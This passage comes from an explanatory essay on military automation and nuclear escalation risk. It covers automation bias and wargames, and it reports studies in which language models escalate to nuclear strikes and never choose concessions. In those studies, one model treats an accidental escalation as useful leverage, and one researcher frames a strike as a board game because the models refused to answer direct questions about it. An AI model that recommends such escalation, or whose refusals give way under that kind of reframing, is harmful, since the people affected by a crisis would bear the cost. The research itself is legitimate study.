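Both reports are true, but neither mentions that B's software mistook a surveillance drone for an attack. Analysts might need hours to find that out, and until then each president would believe that the other side had started the fighting. A's president would also have to account for 20 deaths.

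People could have stopped this at several points. One of B's officers might have remembered that the same drone flew past every evening. A's commander might have accepted the loss of a drone, and B's commander might have refused to fire at a ship with people aboard. Human officers also make mistakes, as the Soviet generals did when they shot down the U-2 over Cuba, but Kennedy could then decide how to respond to the loss of one plane.

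The chance of a rare error grows with the number of encounters. If the fleets met 20 times a day for two weeks, and B's software made this mistake once in 500 encounters, the chance of at least one mistaken shot would be 1 − 0.998²⁸⁰, or about 43 per cent.

The rule for return fire matters more than the error rate. If A's boats could shoot only at incoming missiles, the encounter would have ended in the first minute with one lost drone. This kind of automatic defence can also make it easier for leaders to wait, because it keeps sailors alive.

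A slower response also leaves time to find mistakes. In spring 2026, American forces planned to intercept a Chinese ship until officials found that a chatbot had misidentified its cargo (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

### What the flash crash explains

Writers who worry about such chain reactions often call them "flash wars", after the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. According to the regulators' report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, an investment fund had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a rate of 9 per cent of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and passed them rapidly among themselves.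 This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

Paul Scharre applied the comparison to weapons in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for CNAS, an American think tank. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Altmann and Sauer argue more broadly that such weapons will lead to an arms race and make escalation in a crisis more likely.

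CNAS's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* (2015) opens with a simpler example. In April 2011 the Amazon price of a textbook on fly genetics passed $23.6 million. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out that two sellers were using programs that set their prices based on each other's. One charged 0.9983 times its rival's price, and the other charged 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each rule may have made commercial sense, but together they raised the prices by about 27 per cent a round. At that rate, a $100 book would reach $23.6 million in about 52 rounds.

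In some ways a war would be harder to stop than the flash crash, because nobody has the authority to pause a battle between two states, and deaths cannot be reversed. In the flash crash, the futures exchange halted the fall by automatically pausing trading for five seconds, and officials later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

But the comparison with the flash crash exaggerates how fast a battle at sea could grow. Trading programs can act thousands of times a second, whereas a missile may take minutes to arrive and a boat carries only a few. The shooting would slow once the boats in range had used up their missiles, which would give officers a chance to intervene. Governments can also forbid their systems from attacking new targets without approval. The flash crash illustrates how sensible rules can combine badly, but it is poor evidence of how far a war would spread.

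*Algorithmic Stability*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, is sceptical about flash wars. It suggests that how much risk of escalation leaders perceive is unlikely to depend on which side has the better AI. This is somewhat reassuring about how leaders would judge a crisis, but it has little bearing on a battle that starts before they hear of it.

### What players did in wargames

No nuclear crisis on public record has involved two automated fleets firing on each other, so much of the evidence comes from wargames. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong and colleagues at RAND, reports on a game about a future conflict in East Asia. The players represented the governments involved and could choose how much autonomy to give their weapons.

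Players used those settings to show resolve and commitment. A player who did this limited his own ability to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws out his steering wheel. The speed of the autonomous systems led to *inadvertent escalation*, in which one side's deliberate act worsens a conflict because that side did not foresee its effect on the other.

Wong and colleagues also concluded that crewed forces might deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to de-escalate. Burgess Laird, who contributed to the study, gives an example in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). A government might reduce its attacks to make room for talks, but a system programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity could treat the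 lull as a chance to attack.

RAND calls the study exploratory. One game can show that a chain of events is possible, but not how often it would happen or whether the same players would have escalated anyway with crewed ships. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* argues that small numbers of runs and uncontrolled variables are normal in wargaming, although other sciences would not accept them.

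*How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) describes a newer game with a similar theme, a Hoover Institution exercise in the autumn of 2025. Keating played a Chinese general, alongside political staffers and China specialists. In the script, an AI-enabled defensive system sends a crisis over Taiwan out of control. Such a game can show how people might react to the incident, but not how likely a real system is to cause one, because the designers wrote the incident into the story.

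### When nobody is on board

The loss of an uncrewed aircraft may be easier to forgive. On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Donald Trump prepared to strike Iranian targets, then called off the attack, by his account ten minutes before it was due. He said he had learned that the strike would kill about 150 people, which he considered out of proportion to the loss of a drone. He also told reporters that a pilot on board would have made a big difference.

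John Bolton, his national security adviser, had wanted the strikes. He writes in *The Room Where It Happened* (2020) that the figure of 150 came from a White House lawyer and was little more than a guess. Trump may also have had other reasons to avoid a war, but he could at least explain his restraint by pointing out that the drone had no crew. An Iranian commander said that his forces had chosen not to fire at a nearby American plane with about 35 people on board.

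This has some experimental support. Erik Lin-Greenberg, in *Wargame of Drones* (2022), had national security professionals play versions of a crisis in which the other side shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. Those who had lost a drone escalated less. Because he varied the type of aircraft and kept the rest of the crisis the same, his result is stronger evidence of cause and effect than RAND's single game.

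But people can still decide how to respond when a drone with nobody on board is shot down. Trump had about a day to decide. If a nearby American ship had been programmed to destroy any battery that fired on an American aircraft, it might have killed the Iranian crew within minutes. Iran would then have had deaths to avenge, even if Trump had later decided against a strike.

Rivals might also be more willing to shoot down drones than crewed planes. If they were six times as likely to shoot down a drone, and each loss were a fifth as likely to lead to war, the total risk of war from shootdowns would still rise by 20 percent.

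### When a conventional attack threatens nuclear forces

Fast conventional forces could also change how a government handles its nuclear weapons. According to Horowitz, leaders may fear losing a conventional war so quickly that they would have no time for a reasoned decision about nuclear use. That fear could push them towards launch on warning or pre-delegation, shrinking the human pause before nuclear use even if nobody had automated a nuclear weapon. However, he says there is reason to doubt this because military planners already expect nuclear use to come when a conventional war is going badly, and their plans allow for stress and short deadlines.

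That reassurance is weaker when the same radars and command posts serve both conventional and nuclear forces. Laird imagines a war around 2030 in which NATO tries to drive a Russian invasion force out of the Baltic region. NATO sends swarms of autonomous weapons against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. NATO's commanders see this as a normal part of a conventional campaign, but leaders in Moscow might see it as the start of an attack on the systems that protect and control their nuclear weapons, and feel pressure to use those weapons while they still could.

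Better surveillance could add to that fear, even while a disarming strike remains too risky to attempt. Suppose an attacker could find and destroy each mobile launcher with 95 per cent probability, independently of the others. Its chance of destroying them all would be about 0.6 per cent against 100 launchers (0.95¹⁰⁰) and about 36 per cent against 20. With 20 launchers, the attacker might well refuse to run a 64 per cent risk of nuclear retaliation, but the owner could still find a 36 per cent chance of losing them all intolerable. It could then give its crews authority to fire, or plan to launch early.

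Countries' beliefs about AI can matter more than its real capability. Experts gathered by RAND thought AI could convince countries that their nuclear forces were increasingly vulnerable and lead them to take drastic steps, according to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018). The resulting RAND paper, Geist and Lohn's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), discusses Russia's Poseidon torpedo, which would have to steer itself across an ocean because communicating underwater is so difficult. Such a weapon may be harder to destroy, but it would also be harder for its owner to recall.

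American planning gives rivals some reason to worry. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop missiles before they leave the ground, and says the military is increasingly building AI into the systems that would predict a launch. A rival that believed such a prediction could trigger an attack would have reason to hide or hurry its preparations.

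### Rules for encounters between machines

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement to stop their navies from provoking each other by accident. It told ships to keep clear of one another, banned simulated attacks such as aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and set up regular meetings to discuss incidents. It did not prevent every deliberate provocation, and in 1988 Soviet warships bumped two American ships in the Black Sea. Horowitz credits the agreement with reducing the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly".

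The agreement's definition of aircraft covers only manned ones. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and struck it, and the drone was lost. Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, notes that the pilot's actions would have broken the agreement if the American aircraft had been manned.

Other maritime rules also assume that people are on board. Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* raises the question of how an uncrewed vessel could keep a look-out or help people in distress. CGSR (2025), a research centre at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, warns that legal gaps make it harder to predict how a state will respond when uncrewed vessels are involved.

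Horowitz proposes an autonomous incidents agreement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. Governments would notify each other when they deployed autonomous systems and share information about them, so that a rival would be less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. Interest in the idea is recent. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether such an agreement was feasible. One participant in the resulting workshop thought the group had worked more hours on the subject that day than everyone before them combined.

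The biggest obstacle is that nobody can tell from outside how much autonomy a boat has. An inspector could check the software in port, but the owner could change it the next day, and no government would want to show a rival how its weapons choose targets. It would also be hard to prove after a shooting that a software error had caused it. Horowitz expects the agreement to work best in peacetime, which limits its value in a crisis, when leaders would need it most.

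Rules about visible behaviour are easier to enforce. Each side could mark its uncrewed vessels, keep its drones a set distance from the other side's boats and announce where it is testing autonomous weapons. In the encounter between A and B, a minimum distance would have prevented the mistake by keeping A's drone too far away to look like an attack. A telephone line between the capitals would have helped only after the destroyer had been hit.

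Shugart thinks the United States and its allies should adopt such rules even if China does not, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*. This makes sense because either A or B alone could have prevented the battle. A could have kept its drone away or waited for an officer's approval before firing on B's boat, and B could have required an officer's approval for the first shot. However, a side that waits may lose more boats if the attack is real.

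## When a person decides and a machine advises

An officer who has to approve the first shot can prevent a mistaken one only by disagreeing with the software that recommends it. If he always agrees, he adds little more than a few seconds of delay. Governments that promise to keep a human in the loop are promising that a person will decide, but how that person treats the machine's advice determines whether he still deliberates, doubts or refuses.

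A person can trust a machine's advice too much or too little. Trusting it too much is called *automation bias*, and it can lead someone to act on wrong advice, such as a false report of an attack, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Trusting it too little is called *algorithm aversion*, and it can lead someone to reject correct advice.

| | The person follows the machine | The person overrules the machine |
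|---|---|---|
| **The machine is right** | Normal operation | Algorithm aversion (often said of the USS *Vincennes*, 1988) |
| **The machine is wrong** | Automation bias (often said of the Patriot crews, 2003) | A mistake avoided (Petrov, 1983) |

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies whatever the radar tracks, and the crew can approve each shot or let the system fire automatically.

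On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both men on board. The computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew thought they were its target and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

Britain's Ministry of Defence inquiry, published in 2004, found that the computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad for the war in Iraq, and that the transponder that should have identified the Tornado as friendly was probably not working. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a nearby battery and did not have the full picture of the aircraft around them. They had practised recognising threats but not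 false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

Ten days later a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the computer was showing a ballistic missile that did not exist. By his account, an officer ordered the launchers brought to readiness, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired without anyone ordering it to.

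The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. That would make sense during a heavy missile attack, but coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, and the Patriots faced only nine ballistic missiles. If the computer had misclassified one friendly flight in 1,000 as a missile, it would have given 41 false alarms alongside nine real ones.

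Automation bias is only part of the explanation. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) distinguish an operator's own over-reliance on a machine from procedures that require him to trust it too much. The Patriot crews were closer to the second case, because a more sceptical crew would have had to go against its training.

### The *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards the ship. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification.

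The navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had recorded the airliner climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, but crew members told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was descending. One operator also reported a military code, which probably came from another aircraft on the ground at the airport the airliner had just left. Fogarty thought that the crew, under stress and expecting an attack, had unconsciously distorted the data to match that expectation.

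The *Vincennes* is an imperfect example of algorithm aversion, because apparently nobody looked at the correct altitude and decided that the computer was wrong. Operators misread or misremembered the numbers, and the display made this easy because they had to compare successive readings to tell whether a plane was climbing. Rogers had less than four minutes to decide. David Carlson, who commanded a nearby frigate, later wrote that he had followed the same plane and concluded that it was no threat.

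A rule to trust the computer would probably have saved Flight 655, but it helped to destroy the Tornado. More time and a second opinion would have helped in both cases. The Patriot crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown them their mistake, and Rogers fired without getting Carlson's view.

### Accurate machines and trusting people

Linda Skitka and colleagues tested both forms of automation bias in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students monitored a simulated flight using gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, about 65 per cent followed it, even though the gauges contradicted it.

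Greater accuracy can make this worse. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. People who never see a machine make a mistake have little reason to keep checking it.

A more accurate machine can therefore make the human-machine team less accurate. Suppose a warning system gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000 and the officer on duty rejects nine out of ten of them. Together, the officer and machine accept a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Now suppose a new system gives a false alarm on only one day in 5,000, but the officer trusts it more and rejects only one in ten. Together they accept a false alarm about once in 5,600 days, almost twice as often as before, even though the new system gives one-fifth as many false alarms.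 The new system would be an improvement only if the officer still rejected more than half of its false alarms.

People can also lose trust in a machine. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched a forecasting program make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. Officers in a warning centre might trust a system too much until its first serious false alarm, then too little when a real attack might come.

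Fear of blame may also influence officers. An officer who follows a system with an excellent record can say afterwards that anyone would have done the same, whereas one who overrules it has to defend his own judgement. But people are generally blamed more for harmful actions than for harmful failures to act, according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite. That could make an officer more willing to hold back. Nobody knows which pressure would be stronger if the warning concerned a nuclear attack.

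### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. The cadets had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or the enemy's, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten test rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds.

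In most rounds, the cadets gave an answer and then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI system or a human analyst. They could keep their answer or change it. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. The instructions described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still being tested.

For comparison, Kahn and colleagues used 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. All had attended university and were 25 or younger.

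In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough detail to check the answer, wrong advice from the AI led cadets to change their answer about 8 per cent of the time and members of the public about 18 per cent. These two estimates are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Such changes occurred in 3.9 per cent of all the cadets' easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, and 9.0 per cent of the public's.

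The cadets also sensibly changed their answers more often when they knew the adviser was well tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when they knew it was not (4.6 per cent). The public hardly distinguished between the two. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person mattered much less to the cadets.

Their training may explain these results, but the study cannot prove it. The cadets were better at recognising the aircraft, with 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent for the public, so they may have needed advice less. However, practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice, which counts against this explanation. The cadets also took the test three years after the public, when AI was more familiar.

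The two groups scored almost the same on algorithm aversion, at 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. These figures are weak evidence of distrust because they count the rounds in which someone kept an answer after receiving correct AI advice, and they seem to include rounds in which that answer was already correct. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may have kept their answers out of confidence rather than distrust of the machine.

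The experiment's results are encouraging about training, but they are weak evidence about a decision to launch nuclear weapons. The cadets could check the advice against the picture in front of them, but a president cannot look at the missiles. They also committed to an answer before seeing the machine's, which probably made them harder to sway, whereas in a warning centre the machine's assessment usually comes first. Nobody would die if a cadet was wrong, and the reward for taking part was a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of the marks for a course. The advice was wrong about half the time, while a real warning system might be right for years before it made a mistake.

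*The Nuclear Biscuit*, a virtual-reality simulation by Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt, puts participants in a position more like the president's. They hear that missiles are coming and get a few minutes and a short list of retaliatory strikes. Most early participants chose one of the strikes. They were not presidents and knew it was a simulation, so this is weak evidence about real leaders. But it suggests that people can be fully in the loop and still choose an option from the list they are given.

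### Language models as players

A *language model* is a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to produce text in reply to a request, or *prompt*. It can write the list of options. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) imagine a staff officer at the American military headquarters for Europe who gives a language model data on Russian troop movements and asks it how to deter an attack.

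In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves.

Each turn, a model wrote an assessment of the situation and then predicted the other side's move. Next it announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities.

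| Share of each model's games | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to where they had been before the crisis, which made up about 7 per cent of choices. Opponents reduced their level of escalation after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and strikes.

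GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in all of them, compared with 17 per cent of games without a deadline. It won 75 per cent of the games with a deadline and lost all the others.

The results don't show that time pressure alone turned a cautious model into a reckless one, because the scenarios differed in more than their deadlines. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario. In one scenario with a deadline, the prompt said that the enemy was about to launch a massive nuclear strike and that failing to act first meant "certain destruction". Another warned of the overthrow of the government and said that all options must be considered. The scenarios without a deadline were about alliances and shifts in power.

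Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars were accidental. In the simulation, a nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of being accidentally moved one to three steps up the scale. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and, in the other, a series of tactical strikes it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule turned both into attacks on the enemy's capital and population. This could happen only because GPT-5.2 had already come within a few steps of all-out war. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately in one game.

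Only the side that had the accident knew it was an accident. In some of the models' written reasoning, this was an advantage, because the opponent might now believe the model was willing to take wild risks. Kennedy faced a similar uncertainty after a U-2 was shot down over Cuba, and he decided to wait.

### Why the games ended so badly

The scoring rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that made a concession would usually lose territory. Threats to destroy cities counted for much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon. The models received descriptions of the actions and the changes in territory, but not the actions' point values.

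The game also had no equivalent of the secret trade over the missiles in Turkey. Khrushchev got something in return for withdrawing, while a player who withdrew in Payne's simulation mostly fell behind. The models' refusal to make concessions is still striking, because a model could have made a symbolic gesture without losing much. But it is weaker evidence of what they would advise in a crisis where both sides could gain from a settlement.

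People never played the game, so nobody knows how often they would have used nuclear weapons under the same rules. People readily do things in board games that would horrify them in real life. Max Lamparth and colleagues made a more direct comparison in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), where language models and national-security experts played the same wargame about a US-China conflict. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with the details of the scenario. But that game had no nuclear options, and the models tested are now old.

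A model's written assessment helps a leader only if it can change the recommendation that follows. The models had to write out their thoughts before every move, which looks like the deliberation a human pause allows, and they often identified the danger. In one game Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, and on the same turn it threatened a strategic nuclear strike. Gemini wrote that an opponent's empty threats might hide preparations for a real attack, but then predicted only another threat just before GPT-5.2's final strike.

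### The same question, asked five times

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used short written scenarios instead of a long game. The benchmark is a joint project of the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI. In its 76 scenarios about escalation, a model had to recommend one of five actions to a nuclear-armed state:

- no escalation
- a threat of conventional force
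- the use of conventional force
- a threat of nuclear force
- the use of nuclear force

They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8 per cent (ERNIE) and 23 per cent (GLM) of their answers, and almost all of these were threats. Claude never recommended using nuclear weapons, and no other model did so in more than 2 per cent of its answers.

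Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option at least once and a non-nuclear one at least once. An official who asked only once would not see this variation.

Gemini gave the most consistent answers, with all five agreeing on 72 per cent of the questions. It also recommended nuclear use most often, so consistent advice is not necessarily cautious.

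The answers also depended on which country was making the decision. Averaged across the models, the share of nuclear threats and strikes was 31 per cent when the prompt named North Korea and 10 per cent when it named the United States. This could reflect real differences in policy, since some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early. Sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect. They increased the share by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but did not change it significantly for the other five models.

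A list of five actions leaves out much of what a good adviser might suggest. As Jensen and colleagues point out, a model could not recommend sending private signals, consulting allies or asking for more information. When they added "None of the above" to a small sample of the escalation questions, the models chose it 19 per cent of the time. Across all the topics in the benchmark, the alternatives the models proposed mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them. In October 1962, Kennedy's advisers similarly reworked an existing option when they began to treat the blockade as an alternative to bombing rather than an addition to it. The main benchmark cannot show whether a model would have helped them do this.

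### A launch order in English and in Japanese

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on a single decision. The prompt described a board game between two countries, Alpha and Beta, and told the model to help Alpha win. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons. In the last round, the model could launch them, destroy Beta and win without risk of retaliation. The prompt did not mention civilians or morality.

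In one version, where Alpha was already far ahead and did not need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs when the prompt was in English and in none when it was in Japanese. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. When Alpha was losing, it launched in at least 90 per cent of runs in either language.

Touchent then varied the language of the prompt and the language in which the model had to reason. In the version where Alpha was ahead, Claude Sonnet's launch rate with an English prompt was 40 per cent without an instruction on which language to reason in, 93 per cent when it was told to reason in English, and 37 per cent when it was told to reason in Japanese. The language of the reasoning therefore mattered more than the language of the prompt.

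The Japanese reasoning more often mentioned civilian deaths or a moral duty not to launch. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, with its many words for the victims of the atomic bombs, has shaped the models. This explanation is plausible but unproven. The reasoning almost never mentioned Hiroshima, and French also reduced Claude Sonnet's launches to zero when Alpha was ahead. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Japanese cut the launch rate from 53 to 13 per cent, but French and Portuguese raised it to 100 per cent.

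Five of the nine models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2) launched in most runs regardless of the language. Launching was the winning move in the game, and the rules did not penalize it. Touchent presented the decision as a game because several models refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike. His launch rates therefore do not measure how likely a model is to recommend a real strike.

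GPT-5.2 appears in all three studies, which makes it possible to see how much the set-up matters.

| Test | GPT-5.2's task | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country through a crisis of up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a country through a crisis of 12 to 20 turns | Every game |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five actions in a written scenario | Under 2% of answers |
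| Touchent | Make the last move in a board game against a country without nuclear weapons | 93–100% of runs |

The rows count different things, and a long game gives a model many more chances to use a weapon than one question does. Even so, calling GPT-5.2 cautious or aggressive makes little sense without describing the task. A government choosing a model for its staff would learn little from such a label and would have to test the exact system it planned to use, with the same instructions and data.

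The models in these studies date from early 2026 or before, and their developers have since released newer ones. The results do not show a steady trend from older to newer models. In the English version of Touchent's test, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched unless Alpha was losing, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same generation, often launched when Alpha was not losing.

### Asking for restraint

Officials might be able to make a model's advice safer by rewording the prompt. Elbaum and Panter tried this with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They adapted a wargame by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, whose paper *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) found that five older models all tended to escalate. Mistral-7B played eight countries over 14 simulated days, and each action received an escalation score, from −2 for steps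 such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

| Change to the set-up | Fall in the average escalation score |
|---|---|
| Add a short summary of research on escalation | 8% |
| Ask the model to balance its aims against the risk of a bad reaction | 28% |
| Ask the model to write about ways to de-escalate before acting | 57% |
| Make the model's word choices almost free of randomness | 48% |

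The model had rarely used nuclear weapons before, and with the de-escalation prompt it stopped using them altogether. The countries still became more aggressive over the 14 days, but their score on the last day was 6.5 instead of 11.1.

Telling the model about the dangers of escalation had much less effect than making it write about how to avoid them. This may help explain why the written assessments in Payne's games had so little effect. His models had to assess the situation and predict the opponent's move, but they didn't have to look for ways to avoid escalation.

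Elbaum and Panter tested one small model in one game that began in peacetime, which is not enough to support their conclusion that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a lower score could mean wiser policy or giving in. And if a model always recommends restraint because its prompt asks for it, a leader learns nothing from it about the crisis he faces and has no more reason to believe it than an adviser who always recommends bombing.

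### Could good advice lengthen the pause?

Decision-support software could still give a president more time to decide. In Blair's timeline of a Russian missile attack, the president has about seven minutes. The deadline depends on when the missiles would arrive, so any time saved in detection, assessment and briefing can go to the president. If software cut three minutes from those steps without adding errors, the president would have about ten.

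In a conventional war, commanders can use the time a machine saves them to attack faster. Kahn and colleagues describe the Maven Smart System, American software that helps find and identify targets. Using it, a unit of twenty people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, it reportedly gave senior commanders in minutes information that had previously taken hours or days, and American forces struck thousands of targets in a short time. Nobody has published how long the commanders considered each target. But the system was designed for speed, and a faster conventional war leaves political leaders less time to stop it.

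The software could also help people make better use of the time they have. It could ask an officer for his own judgement before showing him the machine's, as the West Point experiment did. It could show which sensors disagree, or how often the system has been wrong. A language model could list innocent explanations for a warning, or produce five recommendations instead of one so that a leader could see whether they conflict. The crew that shot down the Tornado might have held fire if they had seen a message that the classification was uncertain and might change within seconds.

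These ideas depend on people using the advice to question their first impression. A well-written summary could have the opposite effect if it makes a doubtful story sound complete. The experiments do not settle which is more likely, because they tested human responses and model recommendations separately. The West Point study measured how people respond to a one-line recommendation about a picture. The language-model studies measured what the programs recommend when no person has to accept or reject it. Jensen and colleagues list research on people and models working together as future work.

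Decision support is easier to justify for checking a warning than for choosing a response. Engineers can test whether software notices that a radar and a satellite disagree, and an officer can look at both readings. No similar test exists for advice on whether to threaten, strike or wait, because experts disagree about the right answer and nobody can replay the crisis. The president would have to judge that advice by how convincing it sounded, perhaps with only a few minutes to find its flaws.

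## Promises of human control, and measures that would lengthen the pause

Governments have mostly answered worries about AI in nuclear command by promising to keep a human in the loop. A president who has to judge a machine's advice in a few minutes still meets that description. The promises sound alike, but they differ in how much of the process a person has to control.

### What the promises cover

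In a 2022 paper submitted to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain "human control and involvement" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to at least some of the machines used to advise the president, because a satellite warning informs his decision, as a staff briefing does. In its *Nuclear Posture Review* of the same year, quoted in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for the same kinds of action, and included decisions to stop using nuclear weapons as well as decisions to start.

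Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower promise in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House said they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and China's official summary echoed this, according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). A government could let AI write every warning and list of options and still keep this promise, as long as a person gave the order.

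In section 1638 of the defence act for 2025, the US Congress said that people should still have to take "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use, whatever part AI plays in deterrence. A positive action is something a person has to do, so a system that fires unless somebody cancels would go against the principle. But the clause covers only how officers carry out the decision, not how the president reaches it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* describes the section as a statement of policy, and a statement of policy carries no penalty. Members of Congress introduced a stricter bill in 2023 that would have banned spending federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system, but it did not become law.

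| Commitment | What people must control | Does it cover warnings and advice? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Actions "critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions | Yes, if they are "critical" | Political promise |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No | Political promise |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | The execution of the president's decision | Not in the clause on human action | Policy statement in US law |
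| UN General Assembly resolution, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Yes | Recommendation |
| India's statement, October 2026 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No | Speech at the UN |

### Russia, India and Pakistan

Up to seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have committed themselves to human control, depending on the count. A count of seven presumably includes Russia, whose commitment is doubtful.

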